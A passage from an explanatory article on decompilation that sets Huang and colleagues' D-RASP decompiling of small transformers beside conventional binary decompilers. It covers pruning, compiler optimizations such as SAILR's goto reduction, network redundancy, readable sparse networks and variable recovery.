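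The network's own equations are a shorter exact program, with a line or so per component, but their variables are vectors in the residual stream, and a reader can't tell what the coordinates mean. Huang and colleagues get readable coordinates by following every path through the network separately, which makes the program longer. Earlier translations of transformers into logic typically wrote a formula for each dimension of the residual stream, so they grew with the network's width. The length of the D-RASP program depends only on the numbers of layers and heads.

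### Pruning without writing the program out

Huang and colleagues avoid generating the 16 million lines by pruning the network in three stages, each finer than the last. A single cut in an early stage removes many lines that would otherwise appear later.

The first stage works on connections between whole components. Because of the residual stream, each head or MLP receives the output of every earlier one. A head has three separate inputs (for queries, keys and values), and pruning can cut a connection to any of them. Using a method adapted from Li and Janson (2024), the researchers give each connection a probability of survival, and each component a constant vector that replaces its output wherever a connection is cut. They adjust all of these together by gradient descent to minimize

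$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_x \,\|\, \tilde p_x\big) \;+\; \lambda \cdot (\text{expected number of connections}),$$

where $p_x$ and $\tilde p_x$ are the output distributions of the original and the pruned network on input $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The constants for layer normalization are fitted at the same time. The learned replacement vectors disturb later layers less than zeros would.

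The second stage unfolds the remaining heads into paths. A head that still receives three variables through its values becomes three senders, and the optimization can drop any of them. The researchers also try to split each MLP into a sum of functions of one variable each, which are easier to interpret. They do this by training small new MLPs to reproduce the network's output. From this point on, the program can contain parts that were never in the network, and the only way to know whether they do the same job is to test them.

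The third stage expands the attention scores into products, as in the four-term formula, and prunes individual `select` operations. A term with a constant key adds the same amount to every position's score, and the softmax cancels it, so removing it changes nothing. A term with a constant query still gives some keys higher scores than others, so D-RASP needs selectors that read only the key.

A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter and usually less faithful program, so the researchers repeat the process with many values of $\lambda$. They count a decompilation as successful if some program reaches a match accuracy of at least 90%, and they keep the shortest program that does. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position scored in training, so in a copying task, one wrong symbol in a long string makes the whole input a mismatch. The researchers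 say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. It allows the program to differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

Different runs are not guaranteed to reach the same result, but they mostly did. For 10 of the 21 models examined, every run above the threshold produced the same program. For 17, each run's graph either contained the published graph or was contained in it.

### Matching what is left against a library

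After pruning, the program is short but still full of learned numbers. The researchers try to replace these with primitives, simple named operations from a library they wrote by hand.

For an MLP that reads one variable $w$, they collect 20,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. They apply a candidate function $f$ to the inputs and use least squares, which has a closed-form solution, to find the matrix $C$ that minimizes $\lVert v - C f(w) \rVert^2$, where $v$ is the MLP's output. Then they replace the MLP with $C f(w)$ and measure match accuracy again. If it is high enough, $f$ becomes the new operation and later matrices absorb $C$. The candidates include leaving the input unchanged, sharpening a distribution, and "hardening" it into a vector with 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere.

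Some MLPs can't be split because they combine their inputs. These have a shorter list of candidates, including a Cartesian product, which makes an entry for every combination of input symbols. One network had learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighboring symbols repeats. Its first MLP computed a Cartesian product to represent each symbol together with the two before it.

For the matrices in `select` and `project`, the library contains patterns such as `k==q` (attend to keys equal to the query) and `k==q-1` (attend to the preceding position). The researchers try them in a fixed order and accept the first that preserves at least 95% of the match accuracy reached by pruning. If none does, they push the learned entries toward zero and then toward whole numbers, as long as the program still matches well enough.

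In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLPs. Average match accuracy was 95% both before and after the replacements, but some programs became less accurate. For example, one network had to solve three majority votes whose inputs were interleaved. Its pruned program agreed with it on 92% of inputs, which was above the threshold, but the more readable version with primitives agreed on only 80%, which was below it.

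### Finding the most frequent letter

In one of the tasks, the network reads a string of letters between two marker tokens, BOS for the beginning of the sequence and SEP for the separator, and has to name the most frequent letter. Huang and colleagues decompiled a one-layer and a four-layer network for it, each with four heads per layer. The exact translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, as computed above. Pruning reduced both to three lines. With a special rule for the marker tokens left out, they are:

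```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list `s=[]` means no selectors remain. All scores are then zero, so the softmax gives every position the same weight, and `a1` holds each symbol's share of the input so far. For the input BOS, o, b, r, o, SEP, the entries at the last position are 2/6 for `o` and 1/6 each for `b` and `r`. The second line uses the identity matrix, so each letter's share becomes its own output score. The library scales its matrices by 10,000, which makes the scores about 3,333 for `o` and 1,667 each for `b` and `r`. The last line converts these scores into a near-certain prediction of `o`.

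Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks from different random starting points. Pruning produced seven different graphs, but all ten networks yielded the same program, because the program does not depend on which head does the averaging.

The three-line program is slightly more accurate than the network it came from. The one-layer network gets 98.4% of strings of length 101 to 150 right, while its program, after rounding, scores 100% on lengths up to 150. The program agrees with the network on 99% of inputs, so most of the disagreements are probably mistakes by the network that the program doesn't reproduce. That would be a problem for someone decompiling the network to find its bugs.

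### Copying a string

Another network had two layers with one head each and learned to copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice. Given BOS, 14, 23, 6, 9, SEP, it should continue with 14, 23, 6, 9 and then EOS, the marker for the end of the sequence. By the same formula as before, its exact translation has 132 lines. The extracted program has seven. Again without the rules for marker tokens, it reads:

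```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2    = project(op=bias)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first two lines store, at each position, the symbol that came just before it. Suppose the network has copied 14 and 23 and has to produce the next symbol. The current token is 23, so the third line looks for a position whose stored predecessor is 23. The only such position holds 6. The fourth line retrieves the 6, and the fifth passes it on as the prediction. The special rules make the copy start with the first symbol, and the constant `bias` ends the copy by favoring EOS when nothing else has a high score.

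This mechanism is called an induction head. Olsson and colleagues (2022) had described it in language models, and other researchers had proposed it as the RASP solution to this task. Here the pipeline found it automatically, and every operation in the program matched a primitive. The program finds the relevant pair of symbols with a single `select`, whereas a circuit for the same behavior would need connections from the output to every position in the string, since the pair could be anywhere.

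### Sorting, and operations without a name

The program for sorting has five lines and comes from a network with one layer and one head. Neither its `select` matrix nor its MLP matched anything in the library, so both remain as learned objects:

```
s1         = select(q=token, k=token, op=(learned matrix))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
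prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

A reader can still work out what the program does. The matrix has a row and a column for every number, and the largest entries in each row belong to keys slightly greater than the query. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the head attends mostly to the smallest number after SEP, so the output starts with 4. At 4, it gives the most weight to 9, the next larger number in the list, and some weight to others. The variable `a1` therefore contains a mixture of numbers in which 9 has the largest weight, and the element-wise operation turns this mixture into a clear prediction of 9. At 15, no larger number remains, so the attention spreads out, and the same operation maps the result to EOS.

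Huang and colleagues interpreted the MLP by feeding it sample inputs and inspecting which outputs it promoted. The hardening function in their library would not convert a diffuse vote into EOS, which may be why the replacement failed. Leaving the unexplained MLP in the program preserves its learned behavior, much as a conventional decompiler can keep a `goto` that it can't turn into a loop. However, the statement that the MLP "hardens" its input only summarizes examples, and nobody has derived it as a rule from the weights.

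A program for checking brackets shows how much such a summary can still explain. The network reads strings of opening brackets `a` and closing brackets `b` with at most four levels of nesting, and lists the symbols that may come next. Uniform averaging gives it the shares of `a`, `b` and BOS, but the nesting depth is the count of `a` minus the count of `b`. BOS occurs once, so its share is one divided by the length, which is also how much each bracket adds to the share of its symbol. On the sampled inputs, the MLP allows another `a` only if the share of `a` minus the share of `b` is less than four times the share of BOS, meaning that fewer than four brackets are open.

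The printed programs also partly meet the demand for tools that show two levels at once. Comments on the relevant lines name the layer and the head or MLP they came from. *Decompiling Transformers*, an interactive companion to the paper by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, lets readers click on a line to see the operation behind it, or switch to a version of the program with more or less pruning.

### Where the guesses come in

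Separating code from data, the step at which a binary decompiler makes its riskiest guesses, has no counterpart here. A model file normally stores each matrix with a name and a shape, and the architecture determines how the network uses it. Nobody has to guess whether an array is an embedding or part of an attention head. (The problem returns if all one has is an executable with the network compiled into it, as in the work on NeuroDeX.)

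Translation takes less work for binaries. An instruction refers to a few registers, and a lifter turns it into a few operations, so the output grows in proportion to the input. A transformer component, by contrast, reads the sum of everything before it. Binaries have a version of the path problem too, since 30 `if` statements in a row allow more than a billion routes through the code, but a decompiler can merge the values where routes meet and give the result one name. The residual stream also merges values, but this merging makes its coordinates hard to read, so Huang and colleagues have to undo it.

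The two methods differ most in how they simplify. With networks, the translation is close to certain, and most of the guessing comes during simplification. A conventional decompiler deletes an operation after establishing that nothing uses its result. Almost nothing in a trained network has exactly zero effect, so the same rule would delete almost nothing. Pruning has to rely on measured effects instead, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies after it. Both kinds of decompiler also recognize idioms using a hand-written library. A conventional decompiler can replace `n - (n / 10) * 10` with `n % 10` because the two are always equal, whereas a network decompiler accepts a primitive because the program still gives mostly the same answers.

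### Larger models

These networks are all small, with at most four layers, and each learned a single artificial task. In their slides for the 2026 conference, Huang and colleagues say that a whole language model probably can't be decompiled into a short RASP program, but that it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. The induction heads in real language models are some evidence of such subprograms, since they do essentially what the copying program does. Huang and colleagues leave the search for these subprograms to future work.

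Staged pruning solves only part of the problem of scale. The published method requires a model that, like GPT-2, learns a vector for each position, and most recent language models encode positions differently. Large vocabularies are also an obstacle. The sorting task had about 150 symbols, so a person could view the whole `select` matrix as a picture. With 50,000 tokens, a single token-to-token matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Its rows and columns would still have clear meanings, but nobody could read it unless it matched a primitive or was nearly empty.

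## Undoing compiler optimizations, and what training does instead

The ten-instruction listing of `digit_sum` in the first section was a plain translation. Vendors usually ship optimized binaries, in which the compiler has rewritten the program to make it faster or smaller. These rewrites should preserve the program's behavior, so a decompiler could translate the optimized code literally and still be correct, but the output wouldn't look like code a programmer would write.

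### Division by multiplication

Division is one of the slower instructions on most processors, and compilers avoid it when they know the divisor in advance. With optimization on, the loop of `digit_sum` looks roughly like this:

```
loop: umull x2, w0, w3
      lsr   x2, x2, #35
      add   w4, w2, w2, lsl #2
      sub   w4, w0, w4, lsl #1
      add   w1, w1, w4
      mov   w0, w2
      cbnz  w0, loop
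```

The register `w3` now holds 0xCCCCCCCD (3,435,973,837 in decimal) instead of 10. The first instruction multiplies the number by this constant and keeps all 64 bits of the product. The second shifts the product right by 35 bits, which divides it by $2^{35}$ and drops the fraction. The next two subtract ten times the quotient from the number to get the last digit, using shifts and an addition instead of multiplying by ten.

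For the input 123, the product is 422,624,781,951. That lies between $12 \times 2^{35}$ (412,316,860,416) and $13 \times 2^{35}$ (446,676,598,784), so the shift correctly gives 12.

The trick works for every 32-bit number. The constant is $M = (2^{35} + 2)/10$, so

$$\frac{nM}{2^{35}} = \frac{n}{10} + \frac{n}{5 \cdot 2^{35}} .$$

Since $n$ is less than $2^{32}$, the second term is less than 1/40. The exact quotient $n/10$ is always at least 1/10 below the next whole number, so adding this term never changes the result after rounding down.

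A decompiler can run this calculation backward. Dividing $2^{35}$ by $M$ gives 9.9999999994, which suggests a divisor of 10, and the bound above proves that this guess is right for all inputs. The decompiler can then print `n / 10` and use the idiom for remainders to recover `n % 10`. Without such a rule, it would print something like `(ulong)n * 0xcccccccd >> 35`, which is correct but hard to read. The only information it can't recover is whether the programmer wrote the division or did the multiplication trick by hand.

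Rules like this one have to hold in the processor's arithmetic, where numbers can overflow. Liu and colleagues found that LLM4Decompile, a language model fine-tuned for decompilation, broke this requirement on a function called `decode6`. The original function divides one number by another and compares the quotient with a limit. LLM4Decompile replaced the division with a multiplication. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but for a width of $10^{10}$ and a height of $10^9$ the product doesn't fit in 64 bits, and the rewritten function returns wrong coordinates. It passed all ten tests supplied with it but agreed with the original on only 66 of 100 generated inputs. Ghidra and Hex-Rays kept the original operations, and their versions agreed on all 100.

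### What other optimizations remove

Inlining replaces a call with a copy of the called function's body. If a program calls `digit_sum` in five places, the binary may contain five copies of the loop and no separate `digit_sum`. Translating each copy in place gives an equivalent but longer program. To recover the function, a decompiler has to detect that the copies match and merge them into one. This is difficult when the compiler has adapted each copy to the surrounding code. The compiler may even compute `digit_sum(407)` during compilation and leave only the number 11, in which case nothing in the binary shows that a function was involved.

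Loop unrolling writes out several iterations of a loop in sequence, so that the processor spends less time on tests and jumps. A loop that adds up four array entries may become the equivalent of `a[0] + a[1] + a[2] + a[3]`. A decompiler can leave this expression as it is, since it's already valid source code. It can also roll the expression back into a loop, because the terms differ only in an index that rises by one. But it can't determine whether the programmer wrote a loop or typed out the four terms.

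Dead-code elimination deletes code that can never run or whose results nothing uses. An equivalent program doesn't need the deleted code, and no analysis of the binary can recover it. Sometimes an auditor should know about the deletion. For example, careful programmers overwrite a password in memory before a function returns, but a compiler may delete the overwrite because nothing reads that memory afterward. The decompiled program then correctly shows that the password stays in memory, while the original source would suggest that it doesn't.

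Compilers also merge duplicate code. If a function returns −1 in three places, the compiler may keep one copy of those instructions and make the other two places jump to it. Copying the instructions back to each place gives equivalent source code that is often closer to what the programmer wrote. But C programmers also share code deliberately, using `goto` to reach a block that cleans up after an error, and source written this way can compile to the same binary as source with duplicate code.

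### Tracing gotos to compiler passes

Merged and duplicated code often leaves the control flow graph in a shape that matches no C construct, so the decompiler falls back on `goto` statements. Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, investigated where they come from. They compiled the GNU core utilities with GCC at a common optimization setting, decompiled 1,150 functions with Hex-Rays, and got 3,002 `goto` statements. GCC can save the program's intermediate form after each optimization pass. By searching these files, the researchers found which pass had changed the function so that a `goto` became necessary. Then they switched the responsible optimizations off one at a time and counted again:

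| Optimization switched off | Gotos that disappeared |
|---|---:|
| Jump threading (skipping tests whose result is already known) | 881 |
| Common subexpression elimination | 331 |
| Switch conversion | 25 |
| Cross jumping (merging duplicate code) | 719 |
| Reordering by estimated frequency of execution | 338 |
| Loop header optimizations | 79 |
| Inlining of built-in functions | 27 |
| Still present with all of these off | 602 |

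The researchers kept the earlier optimizations off while testing the later ones, so a different order might divide the total differently.

Jump threading, the largest item, is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose the source contains these three lines:

```c
if (a && b) first();
second();
if (b) third();
```

If `a && b` is true, then `b` is true as well, and testing it again wastes time. The compiler therefore copies `second()` into the first branch and jumps past the second test:

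```c
if (a && b) { first(); second(); goto skip; }
second();
if (b) { skip: third(); }
```

Basque and colleagues' decompiler reverses this with an algorithm called SAILR. SAILR first structures the function in the usual way and notes where a `goto` was needed. Near each `goto`, it looks for statements that read and write the same locations, here the two calls to `second()`, and extends each match as far as the code still corresponds. If both copies lead to the same place and at least one reaches it by a `goto`, SAILR merges them. It then restores the test `if (b)` after the merged code, so that `third()` runs under the same conditions as before.

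For merged code it does the opposite and copies the shared block back to each place that jumps to it. This step runs after the others, because it would otherwise duplicate code that they had just merged. It also limits copying, so a cleanup block reached from many places keeps its `goto`. Basque and colleagues want to keep such statements because programmers write them on purpose, and version 6.1 of the Linux kernel has 3,754 of them. The whole cycle repeats until nothing changes. According to the documentation of angr, the open-source analysis platform that includes SAILR, this repetition allows each decision to be based on what the output would currently look like.

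Some unwanted jumps arise because the compiler had information that the decompiler lacks. The library function `error` prints a message and, if its first argument is not zero, ends the program. GCC gets this rule from the header file, so it generates no path back from a call that ends the program. A decompiler without the rule treats the call as returning and connects it to the next instructions, which may belong to another branch. SAILR checks the first argument at every call to `error`.

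The source code of 7,355 functions from 26 Debian packages contained 1,367 `goto` statements. For the same functions, Hex-Rays produced 6,115, Ghidra 6,575 and SAILR 2,673. Two older algorithms, DREAM and the one in rev.ng, produce none by design, but repeat conditions or code to avoid them. To measure how far this takes the output from the source, the researchers estimated how many nodes and edges of each decompiled function's control flow graph would have to change to match the source's. The average was 22.6 for SAILR, 22.5 for Hex-Rays, 46.0 for DREAM and 71.3 for rev.ng.

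SAILR's output had fewer than half as many `goto` statements as Hex-Rays's, but by this measure it was no closer to the source. The measure is crude. On one large graph it gave a distance of 306 when the true distance was as low as 4. The evaluation was also limited, because the researchers compiled everything with inlining off and checked the output's correctness only by inspecting a small sample.

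SAILR worked about equally well on code from other versions of GCC and from Clang, although the researchers derived its rules from GCC 9.5. But on 45 functions compiled with Microsoft's compiler, it produced 12 `goto` statements, only slightly fewer than the 14 from Hex-Rays. How well a method that reverses particular passes works on another compiler's code depends on how similar the compilers are.

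### Recovery at different optimization levels

Compilers bundle their optimizations into levels. O0 applies almost none, O1 to O3 apply more and more, and Os favors small code. Kohli and colleagues tested how these levels affect decompilers based on language models. They took 500 C functions and compiled each for nine processor architectures at all five levels, with and without symbols, which makes 45,000 samples. The following table gives re-executability, the share of functions that compile again and pass their tests:

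| System | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Os |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 59% | 56% | 54% | 58% |
| FidelityGPT | 42% | 36% | 32% | 32% | 33% |
| SK2Decompile | 42% | 33% | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| LLM4Decompile, reading pseudocode | 32% | 26% | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| DeGPT | 30% | 26% | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| LLM4Decompile, reading assembly | 7% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The first five start from Ghidra's pseudocode, and Agent4Decompile also revises its output in response to compiler errors and failed runs. Two other systems that read assembly, not shown in the table, never scored above 9%.

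Optimization makes recovery harder, but less so than the rewrites described above might suggest. The difficulty usually increases most from O0 to O1. For Agent4Decompile, the processor mattered more than the optimization level. It recovered 64% of functions on x86-64 and about 41% on the compact instruction set of ARM microcontrollers. These results probably understate optimization's effect on whole programs, because a benchmark of separate functions gives the compiler little to inline.

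Ghidra may also be reversing some of the effects of optimization before the language model sees the code. In a smaller test on 50 functions for x86-64, Kohli and colleagues gave three general-purpose models the assembly directly. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters fell from 34% at O0 to 16% at O2, and a Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion fell from 34% to 8%. A Gemma 4 model with 12 billion started at only 10% and fell to 8%. The two larger models' scores dropped more steeply than those of any pseudocode-based system in the larger test, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

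Exact recovery, however, was more common at O1 than at O0. Kohli and colleagues also recompiled each function with the original compiler and settings and compared the bytes. Agent4Decompile matched 10% of functions at O0 and 28% at O1, and the other four pseudocode-based systems also improved. This is probably because unoptimized code follows the source closely. At O0, adding a variable or splitting an expression usually changes the instructions, while an optimizing compiler turns many versions of a function into the same code. Optimization therefore makes it easier to find some source that compiles to the same bytes, even though it makes it harder to tell which source the programmer wrote.

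### Training has no passes to reverse

The study behind SAILR was possible because anyone can read GCC's source, switch off a compiler pass and see what changes. Passes also have a fixed goal, which is to improve the code without changing its behavior.

Neural networks acquire their weights through gradient descent. For a batch of examples, the training program calculates how the error $L$ would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves all the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

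$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The purpose of each step is to change what the network does. Researchers can save copies of the weights during training, much as GCC saves its intermediate files, but an earlier copy is a network that performs the task less well. Nowhere in the sequence is there a readable version of the final network that later steps compressed or rearranged.

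Trained networks nevertheless contain structures that resemble the results of compiler optimization. Researchers have found components that duplicate each other's work, computations spread over several layers, and components that serve several purposes. The evidence for these comes from experiments on the finished weights, whereas in a compiled program each would come from an optimization pass that one could look up.

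### Redundant components

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads, which the researchers called name movers, copy the right answer, "Mary", to the output. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over copying the name.

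McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called this kind of compensation *The Hydra Effect*. When they disabled whole attention layers in a language model with seven billion parameters, later layers made up for part of the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards it for having backups, does not explain this result because the model was trained without it.

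Some of the apparent redundancy comes from layer normalization. If disabling a component shrinks the residual stream vector, the final normalization scales up what remains, including any other evidence for the same answer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) estimated that this rescaling can restore up to 30% of a component's direct effect. They also found that compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between inputs.

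These backups differ from the duplicates in a compiled program. After jump threading, the two copies of `second()` are identical and lie on different paths, so the decompiler can merge them and prove that the program's behavior is unchanged. Backup heads are not copies of the heads they replace, and how much they contribute depends on what those heads have done. Pruning tends to remove them because they add little when the main heads are working. The resulting program is simpler and agrees with the network in normal use, but it would wrongly predict what happens if someone disables the main heads.

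In small networks, some redundancy is unused capacity. The four-layer network that Huang and colleagues trained to find the most frequent letter had 16 heads, but the extracted program needs only one average.

### Spread and shared components

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighboring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, while changes to the middle layers did little. This suggests that many of the middle layers make small additions to a shared result, since swapping two of them should ruin the output if each performed a separate step that the next one relied on.

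*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) examined how a 2.8-billion-parameter model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The researchers traced the recall to five consecutive early MLP layers that combine the parts of the athlete's name and look up the sport, but they could not break this block down into steps that a person could follow. A decompiler can fold the copies in an unrolled loop back together because they follow a regular pattern, but the five layers have different weights, and nobody has found a rule that would fold them into one.

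Some sharing is harmless and resembles an ordinary library function. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the name task with one in which GPT-2 medium has to give the color of an object from a list. About 78% of the heads involved were the same, and they seemed to do similar work in both tasks. So the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they did in the name task, which raised accuracy on the color task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

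Other components combine jobs that have nothing to do with each other. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what every head in GPT-2 small contributes and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. (Neurons and directions in the residual stream can also represent several features at once, which is a problem of variables and belongs to the next section.)

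SAILR can separate merged code because the control flow graph lists every jump to the shared block, so each jump can get its own copy. An attention head has no such list. All its roles use the same matrices, and more than one may be active on a given input. The exact translation into D-RASP copies the head for every path through the network, but each copy still contains all the weights, and someone has to work out which of them matter on that path.

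### Debug builds and readable networks

Programmers rarely decompile their own software. To see what it is doing, they make a debug build, for which the compiler keeps the names and line numbers and skips most optimizations. A debug build is much easier to follow than the version customers get, but it still has some distortions. Basque and colleagues attribute about 17% of the unwanted `goto` statements to transformations that GCC applies even at O0.

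The corresponding idea for networks is to train them to be easier to read. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) takes this furthest. In its modified transformer, every variable has a small set of possible values and its own place in the residual stream, as in the models that Tracr compiles. Each head reads from a single position, selected by a rule that pairs each query value with a key value. Gradient descent can't adjust such discrete choices directly, so they are probabilistic during training and fixed at the end. A script then converts the trained network into an equivalent Python program, without pruning.

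These networks learned to sort short lists, check brackets and label names in text, among other tasks. They became harder to train as inputs and vocabularies grew, and their programs were not always short, even when the operations were readable. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to narrow the gap between these networks and ordinary transformers. Huang and colleagues distinguish all this work from their own, which starts from networks with the standard design and training.

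A less drastic change is to remove one inconvenient part from an existing network. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization, which was also an obstacle to the exact translation into D-RASP. They replaced the varying divisor in each normalization with a constant, one after another, while fine-tuning the model so that it could adapt. This worked for every size of GPT-2. In the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, the prediction loss rose by only 0.03.

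With the final normalization gone, each component's term in the score for a token is exactly its direct effect. But attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of patching a component, did not become noticeably more accurate.

Fine-tuning of this kind might let researchers decompile more networks into D-RASP. Huang and colleagues decompiled networks that check brackets nested up to two, four or twelve levels deep, but failed on the network for three levels because they couldn't make its normalization linear. Normalization isn't the only obstacle, though, because pruning usually achieved little on networks that did badly on strings longer than those in training, even when the researchers left normalization in.

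In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person can follow them.

The researchers tested this with simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest part that could still do it. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss. In the quotation task, one neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type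 to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. They found that larger models improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but they could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) start from an already trained model and penalize connections between positions while holding the loss at its original level. On models with up to a billion parameters, about 0.3% of the attention connections were enough to maintain that loss. This makes the flow of information between positions easier to trace, but the MLPs remain as dense as before.

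### Explaining a different network

A readable network may work differently from the one somebody wanted to explain. Debug builds mostly avoid this problem, because the compiler makes the debug and optimized builds from the same source and has to preserve its behavior in both. Two networks trained on the same data have no common source, and training doesn't guarantee that they behave alike on new inputs or compute their answers in the same way. Huang and colleagues found two different programs in networks that had learned to copy strings that had no repeated pairs of neighboring symbols. One program used an MLP to combine neighboring symbols, and the other used only attention.

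Starting from the original weights reduces the risk but does not remove it. Baroni and colleagues examined GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which raise or lower the model's confidence in its predictions, partly through the final normalization. These neurons were inactive in the models fine-tuned to work without normalization. Someone who studied only a fine-tuned model would have missed a mechanism that the original uses, even though the two models predict text almost equally well.

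The objection no longer applies if people use the readable network itself. With GPT-2, removing layer normalization would sacrifice almost no accuracy, but weight-sparse models require too much computation for this to be practical for now. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with maps that translate activations between the two models, in both directions, at each layer. In early tests, they changed a readable feature in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, whose behavior shifted in the expected direction. Researchers can use the sparse model in this way to form hypotheses about the ordinary one, but they can confirm them only by intervening on the ordinary one.

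## Splitting memory and activations into variables

A compiler replaces the variables in source code with registers and memory addresses. It may put several variables into one register or move one variable between several registers, so a decompiler has to work out which reads and writes concern the same variable. Anyone decompiling a network faces a similar problem with activations, whose individual coordinates usually mean nothing.

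### One register, two variables

In the plain listing of `digit_sum`, `w0` holds three different values at different times. The caller puts the argument there, `mov w0, w2` stores the shortened number there on each pass through the loop, and `mov w0, w1` copies the total there just before the return.

Data-flow analysis shows which values belong together. The division at the top of the loop reads the caller's argument in the first round and the shortened number in later rounds. Both values reach the same instruction, so the decompiler assigns them to the same variable, `n`. The function returns immediately after storing the total in `w0`, so no instruction in the loop can read it from there, and the total can have its own variable.

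This split is exact if the control flow graph is right. Every instruction specifies its registers, and the program has finished reading the old number by the time it writes the total to `w0`, so the two variables never occupy the register at the same time.

A decompiler that merges variables it should keep apart changes what the program does. Liu and colleagues found that SK2Decompile, another fine-tuned language model, made this mistake in `decode6`, the function that LLM4Decompile broke by replacing a division. `decode6` arranges numbers in bands of columns. The bands always start 6 columns apart, and each is 6 columns wide except the last, which may be narrower. SK2Decompile used one variable for both the spacing and the width. For index 100, width 16 and height 8, its version returns (8, −2) instead of (12, 6). It still passed all ten supplied tests because none of them reached the last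 band.

### Offsets, structures and types

Memory is harder to divide into variables than registers are. Programs keep many local variables on the stack and address them by their distance from a pointer that may move. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of type inference for stripped binaries, describes how one variable can appear first at `rsp+0x10` and then at `rsp+0x18`. If the program has pushed eight bytes onto the stack in between, these are the same address. A tool that doesn't track the pointer's movement will report two variables.

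The decompiler also has to decide which neighboring addresses belong together. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a structure `Point` with two integers, `x` and `y`. The source sets them to 3 and 4 through a pointer, and the assembly stores 3 at the address in a register and 4 at that address plus four bytes. Hex-Rays turned this into two unrelated variables, a one-byte `v8` and an integer `v9`, and wrote the 3 into `v8` as a four-byte number. In recompiled code, that write will run past the end of `v8`.

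Decompilers infer types from how the program uses each value. An instruction such as `mov eax, [ebx+8]` reads four bytes at an offset of 8 from the address in `ebx`, so `ebx` holds a pointer to something with a four-byte field at offset 8. If the program copies `ebx` or passes it to a library function whose parameter types are known, the constraint spreads. Some tools solve all the constraints together. OSPREY, which Abusabha and Hwang review, treats uncertain evidence as probabilities.

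Variables that the program hardly uses provide few constraints, and learned models can help by guessing from similar code. However, some early models replaced every number in the assembly with the same generic token, which removed the offsets, the main clue to a structure's layout.

When a conventional decompiler can't recover a structure, it prints the offsets. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LOHRE*, show this with a function that looks up an item in a hash table. Here is one line of the source, followed by Ghidra's version:

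```c
index = h->hash_make_key(item, h->hash_size);
uVar2 = (**(code **)(param_1 + 4))(param_2, *param_1);
```

Ghidra treated `param_1` as a pointer to four-byte integers, so `param_1 + 4` points 16 bytes past the start of the structure. It gave `param_2` the placeholder type `undefined8`, meaning eight bytes of unknown type. The line is correct, but the reader has to work out that offset 16 holds the address of a hash function.

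Idioms, a fine-tuned language model, produced much cleaner code for the same function but represented the hash table as a tree. It put the four fields that the function uses at the right offsets but got their meaning wrong. It also added a `tree_node` structure with a parent and two children, for which the binary contains no evidence.

Jiang and colleagues' tool, LOHRE, tests such guesses by running the function. In the hash table, the field at offset 8 is eight bytes wide, so it could be a pointer or a large integer. A language model prepares two inputs that differ only in this field. The function returns successfully when the field holds a pointer to a suitable object, but when the field holds an integer, the function crashes on using it as an address. LOHRE also combines evidence from functions that use the same structure but never call each other, since each may access only some of the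 fields.

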